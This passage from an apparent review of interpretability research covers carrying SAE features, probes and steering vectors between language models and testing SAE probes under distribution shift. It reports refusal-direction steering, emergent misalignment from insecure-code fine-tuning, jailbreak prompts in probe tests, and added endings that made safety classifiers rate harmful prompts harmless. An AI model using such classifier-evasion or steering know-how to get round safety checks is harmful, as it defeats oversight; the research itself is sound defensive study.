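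Suppose both models have the same two features, but the target model represents the first one twice as strongly. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it takes twice as large a change along the first feature to produce the same effect. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because the target's values for the first feature are twice as large and the score must stay the same.

An SAE both reads activations and writes a reconstruction, so it needs both maps. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) map the target's activation into the source, apply the source's SAE and map the reconstruction back. If the original SAE has encoder U and b and decoder D and c, these three steps are equivalent to a new SAE on the target:

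U′ = UN,  b′ = Un + b,  D′ = MD,  c′ = Mc + m

Each entry in the new dictionary comes from one entry in the old one, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards. But the formula produces a direction in the target for every source feature, even if the target has no such feature. If the source is narrower than the target, the carried features also can't span the target's whole residual stream.

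### SAEs, probes and steering vectors within a model family

Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from the same family: Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted the maps on ordinary web text. They penalized errors in each direction, as well as round trips that didn't return an activation to its original value.

The carried SAEs did poorly without further training, leaving 39% to 52% of the variance in the larger models' activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% for the original SAEs on the smaller models. They were much more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the carried weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. That figure includes the computation for fitting the maps, about 1% of a full SAE training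 run, but assumes that an SAE for the smaller model already exists. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took as much computation as the carried weights saved.

Many carried features must therefore be fairly close to useful directions. But the saving is an average over the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show which features those are.

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and transferred them to Pythia-160M, where they were about as accurate as probes trained on that model. Probes that used only a few SAE features were less reliable, and did poorly at recognizing code and natural languages in Pythia-160M unless the researchers retrained them on its activations.

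The steering results varied a lot more. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers took the difference between a model's average activation on text in that language and on English text, and used it to make the model answer English prompts in the other language. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the share of 163 responses that were in the intended language:

| Language | Steered with the model's own vector | Steered with a vector from Gemma 2 2B |
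|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

All of these vectors are equally easy to describe, so describability can't explain why German transferred and Greek didn't. Frequency explains some of the difference, since vectors for languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better. A rare language also has little influence on a map fitted to that text, so the map could have caused the failure even if both models represent Greek similarly. The French result shows that a model's own vector isn't always a good benchmark.

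### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of SAE feature transfer better than others. They divided features into structural ones, which respond to grammar and punctuation, and semantic ones, which respond to meaning:

1. Take a sentence from a large collection of text, such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears."
2. Have a language model write five versions with the same structure but unrelated content, such as "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish."
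3. Run all six sentences through the source model and record which SAE features are active on any token.
4. Label a feature structural if it is active on all the versions, and semantic if it is active on only some of them.

A feature for the last comma in a list would count as structural, and a feature for food as semantic. The labels depend only on the source model, so how well a feature transfers can't influence them.

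To measure transfer, the researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to predicting the actual next token, multiplying the feature's activity by the amount its decoder direction raises the model's score for that token. They did the same for the carried feature in the target model and correlated the two contributions over many tokens. A high correlation means that the feature is active in similar places in both models and raises the correct token's score to a similar degree.

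In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Pythia and Gemma showed roughly the same pattern. One interpretation is that larger models keep much the same mechanisms for grammar and use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific topics.

The fitting procedure may also have favoured structural features. They are active more often and so account for more of the variation in the activations, which means that failing to preserve them adds more to the squared error the map is fitted to minimize. The labels are also noisy. For example, a feature for the word "But" would count as structural if the rewritten sentences all kept that word.

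The bigger problem for the question of interpretability is that both classes contain features that people can describe. The paper's structural examples include nouns after "the", and its semantic examples include geometric concepts and words ending in "-bility". Either class could also contain opaque features. The paper therefore compares two kinds of content, not interpretable features with opaque ones. Other studies made similar comparisons between word fragments and phrases, or between colours and kinds of object.

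The researchers examined two "entropy features" in GPT-2 small, the closest they came to studying features without an obvious trigger. These features have large activations but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts, and they kept both properties in GPT-2 medium. Such features are easier to describe by their effect than by the text that activates them, so they might get low detection scores. This makes their transfer interesting, but two features are too few to generalize from.

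### Refusal, correctness and sentiment in eleven models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a much larger test, with 11 instruction-tuned models from five families and sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source for each of the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs. The researchers carried three "tools", each of which is a single direction:

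- The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- The correctness direction is the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. It picks the best of several candidate answers.
- The sentiment probe is the difference between the average activations on positive and negative film reviews.

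For refusal and correctness, they measured recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

recovery = (result with carried tool − result with no tool) / (result with target's own tool − result with no tool)

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests without steering, 82% when steered with its own refusal direction, and 42% when steered with a direction carried over from another model. The carried direction raises the refusal rate by 40 points and the model's own raises it by 80, so the recovery is 40/80, or 50%. Recovery can exceed 100% if the carried direction works better than the model's own, or be negative if it works worse than no steering.

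Recovery depended heavily on the text used to fit the map. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. The researchers then added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. The correctness results cover two question sets, ARC-Challenge (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For sentiment, the table gives accuracy, and the targets' own probes reached 89.5%.

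| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General plus the tool's own kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

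The refusal figures cover 100 pairs, because one model rarely refused even harmful requests and couldn't serve as a target. In one example, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 7B and asked it for three jobs related to programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual with the general map but refused when the map included the extra prompts.

Just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised average refusal recovery to 102% at one steering strength per model. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%, so the higher figure doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones.

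The 102% is also weaker evidence of a shared refusal feature than it looks. When the map's training data include harmful and harmless prompts, the regression can learn to map the source's difference between them to the target's difference, as long as the source distinguishes them somehow. The 54% from the general map is better evidence that the two models' refusal directions already correspond, because that map was trained without prompts from the harmful set.

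The correctness results are more convincing in this respect. The map used no labels showing which candidate answers were right. The target's unlabelled activations weren't enough to identify them, since a direction built from those activations alone had a recovery of −14% on ARC, compared with 88% for the carried direction. For the carried direction to work, both models must represent something related to correctness, and the map must connect the two representations. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that carrying the ARC direction helps about as much as having 25 labelled questions in the target.

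### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to how well the map's training data cover the tool. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large entries in the map to prevent overfitting. The penalty shrinks the map towards zero along directions in which the training activations barely vary, but has little effect where they vary a lot.

The derivation goes as follows.

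1. Assume that, on the relevant prompts, the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise: hₜ = Ahₛ + a + noise. If the source's tool is δ, the target's own tool is Aδ on average.

2. Describe the source's training activations along perpendicular axes chosen so that they are uncorrelated. The data weight *s* of an axis is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean along it. On average, the fitted map M keeps only the fraction s/(s + λ) of what A does along that axis.

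3. Let S multiply each component of a vector by this fraction. The carried tool is then Mδ = ASδ on average, which differs from the target's own tool by A(δ − Sδ). This error comes entirely from the part of the tool that the data fail to cover.

4. The coverage score is the length of the tool after this shrinkage, divided by its original length: c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖. It is close to 1 if the training prompts vary strongly along every part of the tool, and 0 if they don't vary along it at all.

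Suppose the tool is (0.6, 0.8), the data weights are 100 and 1, and the penalty is 10. The fractions are 100/110 ≈ 0.91 and 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so S turns the tool into about (0.55, 0.07). The tool's length falls from 1 to about 0.55, so the coverage score is about 0.55. If A leaves activations unchanged, the carried tool is about 46 degrees from the original, because the map shrinks its larger component from 0.8 to about 0.07.

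If we add prompts that vary along the second axis and raise its weight to 90, the second fraction becomes 90/100 = 0.9 and the shrunken tool is about (0.55, 0.72). The coverage score rises to about 0.90, and the carried tool is less than one degree off.

The researchers also proved an upper limit on the angle θ between the average carried tool and the average native one:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖Aδ‖

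Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, so κ is 1 if A stretches the tool by that factor and larger if it stretches the tool less. The limit can be very loose. With κ = 1 and c = 0.90, it allows an angle of about 25 degrees, but the angle in the example is less than 1 degree.

Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between the coverage score and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and correctness. For sentiment, the score's correlation with accuracy relative to the target's own probe was 0.45. Recovery averaged 99% for refusal directions with scores of at least 0.95 and 4% for those with scores below 0.8. The ARC results illustrate that the data need to cover the kind of text a direction is applied to. The general map's training data included 600 ARC questions but not their candidate answers, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed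 by an answer.

Coverage may also explain some of Chen and colleagues' results, including their failure to carry over steering vectors for rare languages. Steering vectors that control the format of a response gave weak results, and they suspect this is because they computed these vectors from prompts in a chat format that the map's training text didn't contain.

The score works well for distinguishing between maps, but it can't be used to identify which models share a feature. With the general map, its correlation with refusal recovery across pairs of models was −0.05. This makes sense because the score measures the tool and the training data in the source, while its derivation assumes that the target corresponds to the source. A different measure worked better for choosing a source. The researchers replaced the target's activations with ones mapped from the source and recorded how much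 the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised the general map's refusal recovery from 54% to 67%.

How much of the target corresponds linearly to the source is therefore a separate question. At middle depth, a linear map fitted on all nine domains explained 47% of the variance in the target's activations on new questions from those domains, and a more flexible non-linear map explained 53%. More data might help, since a linear map fitted on 600 questions instead of 5,400 explained only 27%. But if some opaque features don't transfer, we would expect to find them in the half of the variance that the maps left unexplained.

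The derivation does not assume that people can describe a feature, so if two models correspond linearly in the relevant region, an opaque direction with the same coverage should transfer as well as the refusal direction.

Interpretable features may still be easier to carry, because people know what kind of prompt to add for them. For an opaque SAE feature, researchers could instead collect passages that activate it, without having to describe it. None of the studies has tried this. Armstrong and colleagues note that SAE features might need a different kind of map.

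### Less successful transfers

Other studies from 2026 had more mixed results. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to misbehave more generally. Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to unrelated prompts. Syed then computed a misalignment direction as the difference between a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning.

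Subtracting this direction in the model it came from reduced the number of responses with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. After a ridge regression carried the direction to another model, subtracting it there reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 ordered pairs. But in all six pairs, at least one control direction of the same length, such as a random one, had at least half as much effect. Random directions had very little effect in most of the within-model tests. So in these cross-model tests, shifting the target model's activations by that amount seems to have reduced the stray code even when the direction was unrelated to misalignment.

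Poor coverage is one possible explanation. Syed used only 115 prompts to extract and carry the directions, far too few to cover a residual stream with more than a thousand dimensions. Armstrong and colleagues used thousands of prompts, and their random controls had almost no effect on refusal. However, they didn't repeat Syed's experiment with better coverage, so it is still unclear whether the misalignment direction itself can be carried between these models.

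Agarwal's 2026 steering study covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), carried directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. The target's own directions also beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer. Agarwal found that transfer worked less well in models below about 1.7 billion parameters, but Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets had refusal recoveries of 97% and 102%.

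A feature can also transfer as a probe without transferring as a way to change behavior. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted on neutral text. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target model's own probe scored 0.90 and the carried probe scored 0.84, the carried probe would keep 0.34/0.40, or 85%.

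Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. With Armstrong and colleagues' general map, sentiment probes carried between models kept about 80% of their above-chance accuracy, while refusal steering had a recovery of 54%, which fits the pattern. Their ARC result doesn't fit, because the direction recovered 16% even though it only had to identify correct answers.

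Even a probe that works well on a second model may detect something that model barely uses. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one model to predict whether it would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then tested them on other models. There the probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed just 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems.

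Those low figures are not very surprising, because a model could represent how likely it is to be right without using that information to choose its answer. They show why a fair comparison can't rely on probes alone.

Usama and Chang also compared whole layers and found that models were much more similar before the point where a probe could predict whether their answer would be correct (a CKA of 0.88) than after it (0.27). They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer better than findings about how models reason. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because untrained models in their study were more similar to one another (0.86) than trained ones were (0.61).

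### Transfer between versions of the same model

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares transformers with the same architecture and training task but different random starting weights. Their residual streams differed by a rotation that looked completely random, so an SAE trained on one network would read the wrong directions in another unless researchers first corrected for the rotation. About 98% of SAE features still had a close match by decoder cosine similarity, so researchers can miss the rotation if they rely on this usual check.

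If two networks differed only by a rotation, every feature, including the opaque ones, would transfer perfectly once researchers had found that rotation. Probes and steering vectors would transform in the same way, because a rotation preserves angles and lengths. But the unexplained variance in Armstrong and colleagues' maps suggests that models from different families differ by much more than a rotation. The independent researcher who wrote the post specifically asked readers to scrutinize the claim that the rotation is random.

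Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than retraining it from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues carried tools in both directions between four base models, trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models. When the prompts used to fit the map included the kind the tool was built for, average recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC. These results come from a single run, and the ARC results include only two base models as targets.

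Different fine-tuned versions of one model may not need a map between them, because they start with the same axes. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model that could also suppress misbehavior in others. In Syed's results between model families, by contrast, the carried direction was no more specific than random directions.

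### The missing comparison with opaque directions

Armstrong and colleagues' controls rule out the possibility that adding any vector of the right size makes a model refuse. But they can't show that interpretable directions transfer better than opaque ones. A random direction has almost no specific effect in the source model, so it has no effect to transfer and can't stand in for an opaque feature. If adding a direction changes the refusal rate by 0 percentage points in the source, a change of 0 points in the target is no evidence that transfer failed.

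A fair test would compare the refusal direction with an opaque direction that reliably changes the source model's output, even though nobody can explain what that direction responds to. An SAE feature with a low detection score would qualify if removing or amplifying it changed the model's predictions about as much as doing the same to an interpretable feature.

Research on emergent misalignment includes a direction that is nearly opaque. Researchers can make a model misaligned by training a tiny adapter that adds one fixed direction to its activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that such directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction computed from average activations. The two are almost perpendicular, yet both cause misalignment. People can describe the effect of the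 adapter's direction on behavior, but nobody has explained why it works. Carrying both directions to another model would compare one that researchers understand fairly well with one that they don't.

A larger comparison could use Chen and colleagues' method, which already carries every feature in a dictionary, whether interpretable or opaque:

1. Calculate a detection score for each feature in the source model's SAE.
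2. Pair features with high and low scores that have similar firing rates, effects on the source's output and coverage scores.
3. Carry both members of each pair to the target through the same map.
4. Compare the change that each feature causes in the source's predictions with the change that its carried version causes in the target's.

When comparing how well interpretable and opaque features transfer, it is especially important to match the two groups on how often they activate in the map's training text. If that text included many passages that activate the interpretable features and few that activate the opaque ones, the interpretable features would transfer better even if the two models shared both groups equally. Random directions would still be a useful baseline for both groups.

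## Testing interpretable features on new tasks and shifted data

Researchers can also test interpretable features within a single model, by changing the data instead of the model. Most of these studies compare two classifiers:

1. Choose a yes-or-no question about text, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful, and collect labelled examples.
2. Run the examples through a language model and record the activations at one layer.
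3. Train an ordinary probe on the raw activations.
4. Run the same activations through an SAE, pick the few features whose average activity differs most between the two labels, and train another probe on those features alone.
5. Test both probes on data that differ from the training examples, for instance in language or style.

An ordinary probe can combine thousands of coordinates that need not be interpretable, and it can use information the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE probe uses only a few features, so it should have less room to pick up spurious patterns in the training data. For example, if the harmful examples happen to be shorter, an ordinary probe can combine weak signals of length from hundreds of coordinates, while a probe with 16 features would have to use one of them for length.

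This isn't quite a comparison of interpretable and opaque features. The SAE probe's features are chosen for their activity, not their detection scores, so some of them may be opaque. The SAE probe also loses any information the SAE discards.

### Ordinary probes usually hold up better

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, with 113 datasets and the model Gemma 2 9B. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a positive example above a negative one. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation examples and scored it on ordinary test data. Adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score.

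Eight of the datasets had shifted test data, with 300 examples each. Three of these test sets used a different language. Three others, about historical figures, had altered names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two were existing, harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment. Ordinary logistic regression usually did better than the SAE probe on the shifted data. Eight datasets are not many, but interpretable features were supposed to have an advantage in this setting.

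The SAE probes might have done poorly on shifted data because they relied on irrelevant features, or because the relevant features failed on the new data. To test the first explanation, the researchers took three datasets on which SAE probes had done poorly and had a language model describe the eight features in each probe. Another model ranked the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

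The other explanation fits one of these datasets very well. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". That feature alone had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers also tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was less active in all of them than in English and completely inactive in French.

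So the description was accurate for English but too broad for everything else. A detection score based mostly on English passages wouldn't show this. A feature can therefore count as interpretable on one kind of text but be misdescribed on another, so interpretability is itself vulnerable to distribution shift.

### When the training data pick the wrong feature

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property: whether a question can be answered from the information given. They looked for single SAE features in Gemma 2 that predicted this on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. The best features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for ordinary probes.

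Results on other datasets varied widely for both the interpretable features and the ordinary probe. Several features and the probe did well on equations that contained an undefined variable. Some features matched the probe on another set of reading questions but did badly on yes-or-no questions. In a test that asked the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person, the probe did badly and a few features did considerably better.

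Heindrich and colleagues also searched for features directly on the other datasets. At an earlier layer they found good ones for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but these weren't the features they had selected using SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature that works on the new data even when the training examples give no reason to choose it over one that doesn't.

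### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic got different results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are text added to make a model comply with a harmful request. They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a passage in capitals.

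The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this shifted data. Probes on single SAE features couldn't fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To see what the SAE had lost, they trained ordinary probes on its reconstruction of the activations. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on shifted data. The SAE had therefore discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar data but helped on shifted data. This is some evidence that dark matter, which has no descriptions, includes signals that remain useful under distribution shift.

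Anthropic's results were more favourable. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), trained classifiers to detect prompts about bioweapons, then tested them on artificial prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The classifier built on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one built on raw activations. However, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people, at least in the larger of the two models. The researchers described all these results as preliminary.

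Part of the disagreement comes from how the classifiers combined tokens. Anthropic's best feature classifiers used each feature's maximum activity anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When they tried the maximum on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate against ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

The ordinary probes needed an equivalent improvement to make this fair. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate, as Anthropic did, works poorly because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe with two vectors, q and v:

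score = sum over tokens *t* of aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / (sum over all tokens *s* of exp(q·hₛ))

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe measures at each token. When the alternatives included this probe, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

Anthropic also trained its SAEs on extra biology text, which made up 90% of the mix for the translation test. The task may have helped too, since Heindrich and colleagues call bioweapon detection mostly lexical, meaning it depends largely on the words in the prompt, whereas harmful intent often depends on what the user wants done with the text. A dictionary specialized in biology could easily contain the right features for detecting bioweapons but not harmful intent. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

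Anthropic also found that a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error performed about as well as one trained on features or on raw activations. One possible reason is that SAEs with an activity penalty tend to underestimate a feature's strength. The missing part stays in the error and still points along the feature's direction, so a classifier can find it. Some of the useful signal in the error may therefore come from interpretable features that the SAE underestimated, rather than from opaque ones.

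### New combinations of familiar concepts

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition can cause both ordinary probes and SAEs to fail. They study compositional shift, in which the test data combine familiar concepts in ways that never occurred in training.

The earlier directions for French (1, 0), computer code (−0.5, 0.87) and legal language (−0.5, −0.87) illustrate the problem for ordinary probes. Suppose every passage contains two of these concepts, with strengths between 0 and 1, and a probe has to detect whether the strength of French is above 0.5. The training passages combine French with code, or code with legal language, but never French with legal language.

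If the activation is (h₁, h₂), the only linear probe that gets every possible training passage right is one that checks whether h₁ + 0.58h₂ is above 0.5:

| Passage | Activation | Probe's reading | Actual strength of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 0.9, code 0.6 | (0.60, 0.52) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Code 0.9, legal 0.6 | (−0.75, 0.26) | −0.6 | 0 |
| French 0.9, legal 0.6 | (0.60, −0.52) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

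On the new combination, the probe's reading is the strength of French minus the strength of legal language. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses three quarters of the passages in which French has a strength above 0.5.

Retraining on every combination wouldn't fully solve this. To work on all of them, the probe would have to give the same reading however much code or legal language a passage contained, so its reading would have to be 0 along both of those directions. But the three directions add up to zero, so its reading along the French direction would also be 0.

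SAEs have a related problem because they compute each entry in the code with a linear readout followed by a ReLU or similar function. The encoder also learns from the combinations of concepts in its training data. In the paper's example with three concepts in two dimensions, SAEs failed to reconstruct the combination they hadn't seen.

Sparse coding avoids the fixed encoder. For each new activation h, it searches for the code z that minimizes

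½‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where D contains the concept directions. Suppose strengths can't be negative and λ is very small. For the passage with French and legal language, the strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6) reproduce the activation. So do (1.0, 0.1, 0.7), because adding the same amount to all three strengths cancels out. Sparse coding picks the solution with the lowest total, which is the correct one. It doesn't matter whether the combination appeared in training, as long as D is right.

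Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest how much the choice between linear and non-linear methods could matter in a large model. To recover *k* active concepts out of *n*, a non-linear method needs on the order of k ln(n/k) dimensions, while a linear one needs on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(n/k). With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

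Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested the methods on artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 concepts. When sparse coding was given the true directions, it was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it still beat ordinary probes with up to 500 concepts (92% against 83%), but did worse than them with many more. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any number of concepts.

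The researchers also kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This barely helped because the main fault was in the dictionary, where many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found that SAEs can explain about 71% of the variance in artificial data while missing most of the true features.

If SAEs for language models have the same fault, the poor results of SAE probes are stronger evidence about SAEs than about the model's real features. Interpretable features could transfer well even though many dictionary entries don't. The training method seems to make some difference. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained SAEs on chunks of text and used their features to sort scientific papers into eight fields. Its best version correctly classified 82.9% of papers from later years, more than the other SAEs in the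 comparison.

There is still little evidence from real models. On eight ordinary text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for ordinary probes and 94.6% for SAEs. None of these datasets tested new combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. Google DeepMind's ordinary probe also did almost perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the failure in the toy case isn't universal.

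### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

So far the descriptions have been used very little in building the classifiers. Their main advantage may be that they help people spot features that are unlikely to transfer. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such differences from the data, which also stopped the ordinary probe from learning them.

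At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that counted toward a harmless rating in their feature classifier. They wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for an abstract and keywords, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated almost all 900 prompts harmless. The raw-activation classifier had evidently learned the same shortcut, but it would have been harder to discover there. That classifier's most important coordinates corresponded to polite thanks, and endings based on them were far less effective.

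Simpler methods can sometimes find the same shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature for punctuation to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found this by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at the tokens that activated it most.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this kind of inspection into a method called SHIFT:

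1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each SAE feature were set to zero. A quick estimate is −f × (slope of the loss with respect to f), where f is the feature's activity. Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between 0 and f.
3. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects and decide which are relevant to the task.
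4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

They tested it on short biographies, with a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels gave no hint that profession was the intended answer. Of the 67 features with large effects, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

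| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

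A classifier that ignores gender would match the gender label 50% of the time. SHIFT relied on human judgement to choose features, without labels that separate profession from gender, and worked at least as well as choosing features with those labels. The researchers couldn't apply SHIFT to neurons because they found essentially none of them interpretable. The SHIFT result is some of the better evidence for interpretable features, because their descriptions helped predict which ones would still work after the shift.

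The task may have been too easy, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique on LessWrong, found that removing just ten features of the model's input embeddings, which represent individual tokens, gave 85.6% accuracy. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% with a probe on an early layer. One commenter agreed but pointed out that deleting words only works if people already know which shortcut to look for.

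Human judgement of features also depends on accurate descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone relying on that description in SHIFT could easily have removed the feature.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. It selected features by their effect on the unwanted concept, then optionally discarded any that the judge didn't find interpretable or relevant. Across SAEs, scores with this filter and scores without it had a correlation of 0.81, and the judge found most of the selected features interpretable anyway. So if labels for the unwanted concept are available, feature descriptions may add little.

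*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) roughly matched SHIFT's accuracy on the biographies with fewer features and less computation. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) also refined the approach by removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. The critique lists their work among follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, but describes the settings as still fairly artificial.

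### Reusing features across grammatical tasks

Marks and colleagues also looked at whether a model uses the same features for different tasks. They traced circuits for several kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. A circuit consists of the features that produce a behavior and the connections between them.

To complete "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to produce a verb that agrees with the subject rather than the nearest noun. The circuits for these two constructions overlapped substantially. In both, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the intervening phrase, and others promote the matching verb form. They overlapped less with the circuits for simpler sentences, where the verb directly follows its subject.

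Reuse was less likely in the earliest layers, whose features mostly respond to particular words. The researchers excluded those layers when they measured how well a circuit explained the model's behavior on new sentences, because they had no reason to expect features for specific words to help with different words. For example, a feature for the word "teacher" is very easy to describe but of little use in a sentence about secretaries.

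Crowd workers rated features in the circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen ones. The circuits contain only features with a large effect on the output, so this fits the idea that features transfer because they are important. Marks and colleagues didn't compare interpretable and opaque features with equally large effects, so their results can't show whether importance or interpretability explains the transfer.

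### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

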